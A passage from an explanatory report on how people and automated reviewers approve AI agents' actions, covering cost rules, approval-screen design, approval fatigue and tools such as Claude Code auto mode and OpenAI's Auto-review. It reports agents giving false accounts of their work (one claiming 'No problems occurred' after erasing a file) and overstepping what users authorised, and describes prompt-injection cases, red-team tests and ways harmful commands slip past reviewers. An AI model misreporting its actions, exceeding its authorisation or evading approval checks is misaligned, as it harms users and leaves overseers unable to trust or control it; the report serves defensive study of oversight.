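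L is the most contestable number because it depends on whose losses count. A wrong fraud finding cost the Michigan agency little at first but could cost a claimant thousands of dollars. An agency that counted only its own expenses would have found review a waste of money. L should include losses to everyone the action affects, and B should include the trouble that a wrongful refusal causes an honest customer. Some harms are hard to price, so the legal requirements come first and apply whatever the result of the calculation.

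### Estimating the chance of error

The cost rule is reliable only if its estimate of p is accurate. Many systems produce some kind of confidence score, but a score of 98% can be read as a 2% chance of error only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions scored at 98% turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the agent assigns a 1% chance of error to each of 1,000 refunds. With good reviewers, the threshold for review is 2.1%, so all 1,000 go through without review. If 40 of them are wrong, the true error rate is 4%, and the shop should have reviewed every one. Doing so would have saved it about $2,100 after subtracting the cost of the reviews and wrongful refusals.

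To check calibration, the shop groups past actions by their stated chance of error and compares that chance with how often the actions in each group were wrong. If the scores are consistently too confident, a simple correction may be enough. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image and text classifiers of the time were often overconfident. They corrected much of this by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on examples kept out of training. The correction holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so the shop has to repeat the check when it changes the model or starts selling something new.

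The check needs outcomes for refunds that nobody reviewed as well as for those in the queue, because reviewers can't report errors in the 1,700 refunds that skip them. A daily random sample of 20 would cost $40 and yield 600 cases in a month. It would also let the shop find kinds of error that its rules weren't designed to catch.

A useful error estimate must separate risky cases from safe ones as well as being right on average. Suppose the agent estimates a 2% chance of error for every refund, and 2% of refunds are wrong. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it is just below the threshold, so the shop reviews nothing. Suppose also that a tenth of the refunds are for orders that used vouchers, and that 12% of those refunds are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The shop should review every voucher refund and leave the others alone, but it can't use the estimate to tell them apart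 because every refund has the same one.

For the most expensive actions, it may be impossible to check the estimate. If a sample of n actions contains no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that a $50,000 action falls below its threshold of 0.0064%, the shop would need about 47,000 such actions without a mistake, and few organisations will ever have that record. Requiring approval for the whole category in step two makes more sense than trusting a model's estimate that a particular action is safe.

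### When the model is confidently wrong

A threshold on p catches errors only when the model reports enough uncertainty. A model that misinterprets a case may report very little, and the threshold then does not send the error to a reviewer. If the agent has no information about vouchers, it treats the $240 refund on the coffee machine as a routine request with a matching order. The case reached a reviewer only because of the $200 rule, which does not depend on the agent's assessment.

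Fixed rules on amount, destination and type of action are therefore still necessary, even with a good score. It is safest to use the score only to add reviews. A $50 refund can go to a person because its score is low, but a $240 refund that the rules send to review still goes there when its score is high. This adds some unnecessary reviews, but it prevents large payments from skipping review because of a confident mistake or a manipulative message.

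Part of the problem may be how developers train and test language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A refund agent that had learned to respond to such penalties might hand over doubtful cases more readily, but the shop would still have to check that the agent's confidence estimates were accurate.

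### Sending cases to someone who can judge them

Long before language models, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to classify one, in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and a further paper in 1970. The best policy was to reject a character whenever the chance of misreading it exceeded the ratio of the cost of a rejection to the cost of an error. The cost rule reduces to this if the reviewer is perfect (c = 1 and f = 0). The shop should then review whenever p exceeds r/L, which is $2 divided by $150, or 1.3%. Researchers now call this approach selective prediction and generally assume that handing over a case has a fixed cost.

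Reviewers handle some cases well and others badly. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case to a person by considering how that person is likely to decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the predictor and the deferral rule together on examples that include the expert's decisions. The model can then focus on the cases the expert handles badly and leave the rest to the expert.

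In the cost rule, c varies from case to case. Suppose two refunds each have a 5% chance of being wrong. One involves a voucher, and reviewers who can see the price paid catch 90% of such errors. The other rests on a possibly fake photograph of a cracked tank, and reviewers catch only 10% of the fakes. Reviewing the voucher case prevents an expected loss of $6.75 at a cost of $2.38, so it is worth doing. Reviewing the photograph prevents an expected loss of only $0.75. The model's uncertainty is the same for both, so selective prediction would treat them alike, but only the voucher case should go to that reviewer. The photograph case might need a specialist, or a request that the customer send the machine back.

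More recent work considers how many people to ask, as well as whether to ask anyone. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can send a case to several experts at once. The number depends on the difficulty of the case and the experts' quality and cost, so the system makes the second-reviewer calculation separately for each case.

These methods need a lot of data about individual reviewers, and the data go out of date when staff leave, gain experience or get tired. They also share the confident-error problem, since a model that fails to flag a case as unusual cannot reliably pick the best reviewer for it. A shop with two reviewers on shift probably has too few decisions to train such a system well. It can get much of the benefit by using a spreadsheet to estimate error and catch rates for each common type of claim, such as vouchers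 or photographs, and applying the cost rule to each type.

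## What an approval screen should show

Reviewers often need facts that the proposed action doesn't contain, including what the agent did several steps earlier. In the shop, reviewers catch most voucher errors if they can see what the customer paid. The agent's proposed action contains only an amount and a card number, so the shop has to add the price paid to the approval screen.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who saw only this request would probably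 approve it, and the auditor would receive data the user had meant to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Refunds can go wrong in the same way. If the agent gives a customer a $50 credit for a cracked tank on Monday and a $180 refund on Tuesday, the refund matches the price she paid, but she receives $230 in total.

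The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a proposed approval screen, shows the user's instruction, the exact action, its combined consequence and the supporting evidence, including any gaps. A working screen also needs a good set of choices.

### Instruction, action and consequence

The approval screen should show the original instruction word for word. A summary such as "send the invoice report to the auditor" would leave out the restriction the decision depends on. The refund agent works under a standing policy, so its screen should quote the relevant rule. It should also show the customer's message, labelled separately because she can request a payment but cannot authorise one.

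*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) recommends describing the action itself by showing the tool, the operation, the resources it affects, any limits on quantity and the destination. For a refund, the amount and the card cover nearly all of this. An email requires more detail because it can have attachments and hidden recipients.

Even an exact command may not reveal its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that asks to run a routine command to build a program. If somebody has tampered with one of the program's components, the build may also read the user's login key and change their settings, but the request shows only the harmless-looking command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes so the user can review the changed files before accepting them. The method suits files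 better than payments or emails, which the agent cannot send provisionally.

The consequence shown should combine the action with the relevant history. In the invoice case, the ledger shows "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by a statement that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The ledger does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the result with the instruction. For the customer with the $50 credit, the statement could be "This payment would bring credits and refunds on the order to $230. The customer paid $180."

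### Evidence, gaps and choices

Each claim should link to the record that supports it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* also recommends separating the model's summaries from facts that the software has verified. On the refund screen, the price comes from the payment record, while "the tank is cracked" may be only the agent's interpretation of a photograph.

An approval screen should show when evidence is missing. The software behind the ledger can classify an action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and it uses "unknown" when its records are incomplete. If the shop has no record that the customer sent the coffee machine back, the screen should show that, because the reviewer may otherwise assume that somebody has checked.

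*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three buttons: approve, reject and modify, which opens the details for editing. A refund reviewer needs two more, one to ask the customer a question and one to pass the case to a colleague. The labels should name the effect, so "Pay $240" is better than "Approve". The guide also recommends showing how reversible the action is and what happens if nobody answers. In that case, the agent should wait. The guide marks reversibility with a green, yellow or red signal, but "can be cancelled until the bank settles it" would be more useful than yellow.

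*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems, some of which offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", modelled on phone permissions. A reviewer who clicks "always" makes a standing rule for requests they haven't seen, so this choice needs its own screen showing what the rule would cover.

### Facts from a recorder

An agent's description of its own work is a poor source for any of these items. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People mostly publish reports when something has gone badly wrong, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. They do suggest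 that an agent's account is least reliable after a serious error, when a reviewer most needs it.

The facts should come from a recorder, a program outside the agent that logs the calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and results. When an agent writes a new file, the ledger's recorder also marks it as derived from everything that went into it, so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoice rows whatever its name. This can overstate the connection, since the agent may have used only a harmless part of a source, but it preserves the link.

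Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested how much the source of the text on an approval screen matters. They had 15 language models review requests, some of them harmful. When the models saw the agent's description of its action, they caught 30% of the attacks. When they saw a card that trusted software had built from the recorded action, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The experiment didn't test people, who might gain less from the card because they don't read every line.

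A recorder can be incomplete too. In a separate test, the ledger's software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with full records, but only 51 after Hossain and colleagues removed part of the records. A recorder also can't establish facts about the world outside the computer, such as whether the tank was cracked before the customer opened the box.

### Tying an approval to one action

An accurate screen is of little use if the agent can change the action after the reviewer has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could test this, the action could change between approval and execution.

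They take their model from European payment rules. When a customer confirms an online payment with a code, the bank must show her the amount and the payee and link the code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. An agent's approval can work in the same way:

1. Software outside the agent records the proposed action in a standard form and stores it.
2. It computes a digest, a short string that changes if any detail of the action changes.
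3. It builds the approval screen from the stored action.
4. The reviewer's approval applies to that digest, can be used once and expires after a set time.
5. The software carries out the stored action and ignores any later version from the agent.

If the reviewer changes a refund from $240 to $180, the software has to store the edited refund and compute a new digest of it. The agent then can't use the approval to pay $240 or to send the money to a different card.

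Single-use approval would also have prevented the second payment for the coffee machine. After the payment service failed to confirm the first $180, the agent would have had to ask for approval again, and the reviewer could have checked with the bank. This would have delayed the customer's refund if the first payment really had failed. Single-use approval would not have stopped the eleven other duplicates, because those refunds needed no approval.

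Exact binding can create extra work because even a small correction requires a new approval. Kodathala and colleagues let a reviewer leave a named detail open within a limit, such as any amount up to $180. Circumstances can also change while the action stays the same. If a colleague refunds the order by phone while the case is in the queue, the facts on the screen are out of date, so the software should recheck the refund total just before paying.

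### Comparing four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 volunteers, who reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The next added the exact arguments, and a third also showed the original instruction and a full chronological log. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

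| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The added benefit of the ledger, which only reorganised the facts in the log, is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no reduction. The ledger did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

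The ledger had no advantage for violations that depended on a link across several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files, and a diagram might work better, though nobody tested one here.

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis in advance, so they had more freedom to choose which comparisons to report. Professional reviewers may know the work better, but they also see far fewer bad requests and may be more likely to approve them out of habit. The fall in approvals of benign requests suggests that some volunteers became more cautious about every request as well as better at spotting bad ones.

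The shop can use its cost rule to estimate what that caution costs. Compared with the short description, the ledger raised the catch rate by about 31 points and the false-block rate by about 6, and each decision took 17 seconds longer. If the same changes occurred in the shop's queue, where 5% of refunds are wrong, the ledger would prevent about $2.31 in losses per case. Extra wrongful refusals would cost $1.11 and the reviewer's time $0.19, leaving a gain of about $1 per case. If fewer than about 2.9% of refunds were wrong, the ledger would lose money, mainly because reviewers would turn away more honest customers.

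Hossain and colleagues also tested the ledger's software without reviewers, using it to automatically block violations and unknown cases from two small language models exposed to planted instructions. For one model, the block reduced the number of runs with forbidden actions from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120, and the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100. Results for the other model were similar. Blocking violations that software can recognise may therefore work better than showing them to a person.

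### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company, 12 per study, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, people supervised the agent through its normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only half of the people whose agent did this noticed. In another task, a participant believed the log's record of three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained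 two.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the exact gaps mean little. The participants' explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that process more clearly than it shows a wrong number within it.

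For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record of steps. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these estimates are rough, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

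The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also received a tick. A refund screen with a green tick beside "amount matches order" would have the same problem if the agent had compared the $240 with the list price. Showing the two amounts side by side would be safer. Displaying the agent's assumptions was more promising, because participants could see choices it had made without asking, such as treating the family as non-residents.

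### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If the reviewer sees the recommended "$240" first, he may look for reasons to accept it. A forcing step makes him think before he can accept a recommendation. The most direct version hides the recommendation until he has entered his own judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

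When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people without any AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing steps made no significant difference.

People found the designs with forcing steps more complex. A later paper, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), says that users in the experiment gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best, but the differences were small. Average agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" was 3.6 out of 5 with forcing steps and 3.8 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was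 wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between screens.

Specialists may find it less of a burden to have to record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and the other 11 saw the AI's diagnoses together with the X-ray. Deciding first took about as long, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189. When the AI flagged a finding, those who decided first agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the other group. Those who decided first also rated the AI less useful.

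Agreeing with the AI less often sometimes made the radiologists less accurate, because the AI was more accurate than they were overall. On the findings with the most reliable answers, deciding before seeing the AI's diagnoses raised their accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Once they saw the diagnoses, they revised only 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's.

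People who judge a case correctly on their own can still switch to the wrong answer after seeing an incorrect AI assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people testimonies about fictional defendants and an AI's assessment of guilt, which contradicted the testimonies in one of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people also found that the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment.

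The radiologists may have kept their answers because they were experts, but their screen also let them leave their own diagnosis in place, whereas Agudo's participants had to start from the AI's assessment. A forcing step should therefore keep the reviewer's answer as the default and treat the system's as a second opinion. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should settle disagreements, which makes sense for a criminal case but would be expensive for a $30 refund.

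For the shop, a forcing step that takes 30 seconds costs about $0.33. To pay for itself, it must raise the catch rate by at least 4.4 percentage points if 5% of refunds are wrong, or 22 points if 1% are wrong. In the meals experiment, forcing steps reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 points, from 64% to 48%. An effect of that size would justify the step for risky types of refund, but not for every type.

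### Two screens for one refund

A poor approval screen for the coffee machine might look like this:

> **Refund request**
>
> The customer's coffee machine arrived damaged. I have checked the order and everything matches. I recommend a full refund.
>
> Confidence: 98%
>
> Buttons: Approve, Reject

The agent wrote all of it, including the claim that everything matches. The reviewer can't see the amount, the card or the voucher, and the confidence score encourages him to agree. The two buttons also give him no way to correct the amount.

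A better screen takes its facts from the shop's records:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Shop's rule | "Never refund more than the customer paid. Refunds above $200 need approval." |
| Customer's request | "The tank was cracked when I opened the box. I would like my money back." |
| Proposed action | Pay $240.00, once, to the card used for the order |
| Consequence | The customer paid $180.00 and used a $60.00 voucher. She would receive $60.00 more than she paid. |
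| Evidence | Payment record: price, voucher, card, no earlier refunds or credits. Agent's interpretation of a photo, unverified: cracked tank. |
| Not known | Whether the customer has sent the machine back |
| Undoing it | Staff can cancel the payment until the bank settles it |
| Choices | Pay $240, change the amount, refuse, ask the customer, pass to a colleague |
| If nobody decides | The shop pays nothing, and a second reviewer takes the case at the deadline |

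For a type of refund that often goes wrong, the shop could hide the $240 and the consequence until the reviewer has entered the amount he thinks is due. If he entered $180, he would then see that the agent had proposed $60 more. He would still need to see the final action before approving it.

If the system automatically limited refunds to the price paid, the reviewer would have more time for questions they can't answer from the records, such as whether the photograph is genuine and whether the customer should get her voucher back.

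## Reducing the number of approval requests

A good approval screen doesn't help if the reviewer has stopped reading it. This is a particular risk with programming agents, which may ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly to run routine commands. Most research on reducing approval requests therefore concerns programming agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell these agents.

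### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is partly a reasonable response to the work. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading makes the right decision 99.8% of the time. Careful reading almost never changes the decision, so people gradually stop doing it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to describe their own habits favorably, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully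 when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, but this helps only if they can recognize which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task. Anthropic concludes that many people click through the prompts by reflex. The contrast is suggestive, but neither figure measures how often users catch bad actions. Most individual commands are safe and deserve approval, and a user may reject a plan because she has thought of a better design.

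Many users get rid of approval requests themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If these users don't get fewer requests, they will realistically choose to get none.

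### Three ways to decide

There are three basic ways to decide whether an agent may act:

| Who or what decides | When | What still reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Before each action | Every request |
| An automated reviewer | Before each action | Cases that the automated reviewer hands over |
| A standing rule | In advance | Actions for which the rule is "ask" |

An automated reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks another system's actions in place of a person. Most products combine the three. Claude Code now relies mainly on an automated reviewer, in a setting called auto mode.

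### People and software judging the same commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester decided. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

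| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. The testers' rate is close to the 14% assumed for a poor reviewer in the shop's cost rule. A second check by a person would have added little, because people refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed.

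People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason for the fall, but it can't explain why people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have been in a hurry or not understood the commands.

They may also have cared less because they were working in a test environment, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. This is the main weakness of the comparison, along with Anthropic testing its own product. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. An automated reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the result also requires knowing how often each side blocked safe commands.

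Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of the artificial setting, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

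### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a review. The user can inspect those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
2. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones such as "allow any Python program".
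3. Most other actions go to a language model, which gives a quick yes-or-no verdict under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the program ends.

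The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. However, it also removes some useful evidence. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

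The model has to judge whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it relates to the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

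Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it has since become the starting mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 of the program. It adds that a settings file inside a project cannot turn auto mode on, an important limit since a stranger may have written the project. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

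### How often it is wrong

The engineering post also gives error rates, including the false-block rate that the experiment lacked:

| Test cases | Type of error | First verdict only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed it | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed it | 1.8% | 5.7% |

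The second verdict removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

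Anthropic presents auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each request carefully. In its August post, the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live production systems themselves.

Since these first tests, Anthropic has strengthened the automated reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked it with synthetic cases and shared the ones that worked. When Apollo tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic, the overall miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent is likely to attempt on its own, so the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%.

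### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary. By default it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. If the user turns on Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow any action that would cross the boundary.

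Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

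Without Auto-review, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox, since 93% of the actions needed no decision from anyone. Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it judged, a higher share than Claude Code's human users approve, so a high approval rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of planted instruction. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still misled it into approving commands, a kind of mistake that people also make. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* warns that the system evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it would not review a harmful edit to a file inside the permitted folder.

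### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack Claude models in auto mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, using instructions hidden in the content that agents read. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test is not very informative about Anthropic's automated reviewer, because the Claude models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks even with their permission checks off. It is more informative about Auto-review, because GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of the attacks when it had full access and no automated reviewer. Auto-review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of those. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so they may no longer hold.

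Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval. But Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results against planted instructions. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running a test. The download command looks ordinary, but it runs a program that steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

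Outside tests have produced much worse figures than Anthropic's. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one in which auto mode missed up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the automated reviewer's scope. Some of those out-of-scope actions may have been edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows. The gap between Anthropic's 17% and this 81% shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test cases.

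### Judging a command by its effects

Willison's example is hard because the harm is not in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files, and the agent proposes "make clean", a standard command for this. The command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a separate file in each project determines what "clean" does. A person or model judging only the text of the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

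Their system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens.
3. It produces a short report of changed files, attempted connections, and reads of passwords or other protected data.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

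Wu and colleagues built 102 test tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking a twin was always a mistake.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, given only the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
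| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A stricter model is not enough, because without the report, Caper's model prevented much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. When the agent sees the effects of a command also matters. Wu and colleagues tested Zhong and colleagues' file system, which shows the agent its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent often undid its changes, but 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

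The auto mode result is not a fair measure of Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's program with another company's agent model and used an OpenAI model as the automated reviewer. They also designed these tasks around hidden effects, where Caper has the greatest advantage. The gain was much smaller on 682 tasks written by other researchers, where replacing auto mode's built-in automated reviewer with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

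Caper might catch the package in Willison's example. In one recorded test, Caper blocked a script that was presented as a check of a project's components but read a file of passwords and tried to connect to the internet. But an attacker who knew about the trial run could write a program that does nothing harmful until the trial is over. Like the file system by Zhong and colleagues, Caper also works better for files than for payments.

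### Why "ask" is a weak rule

Yan's experiment compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow a simulated agent that handled email, travel and shopping. The agent's excessive actions included buying travel insurance and reading private messages. One group of participants was asked to approve every action, and another wrote standing rules. In the third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant.

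| | Person every time | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
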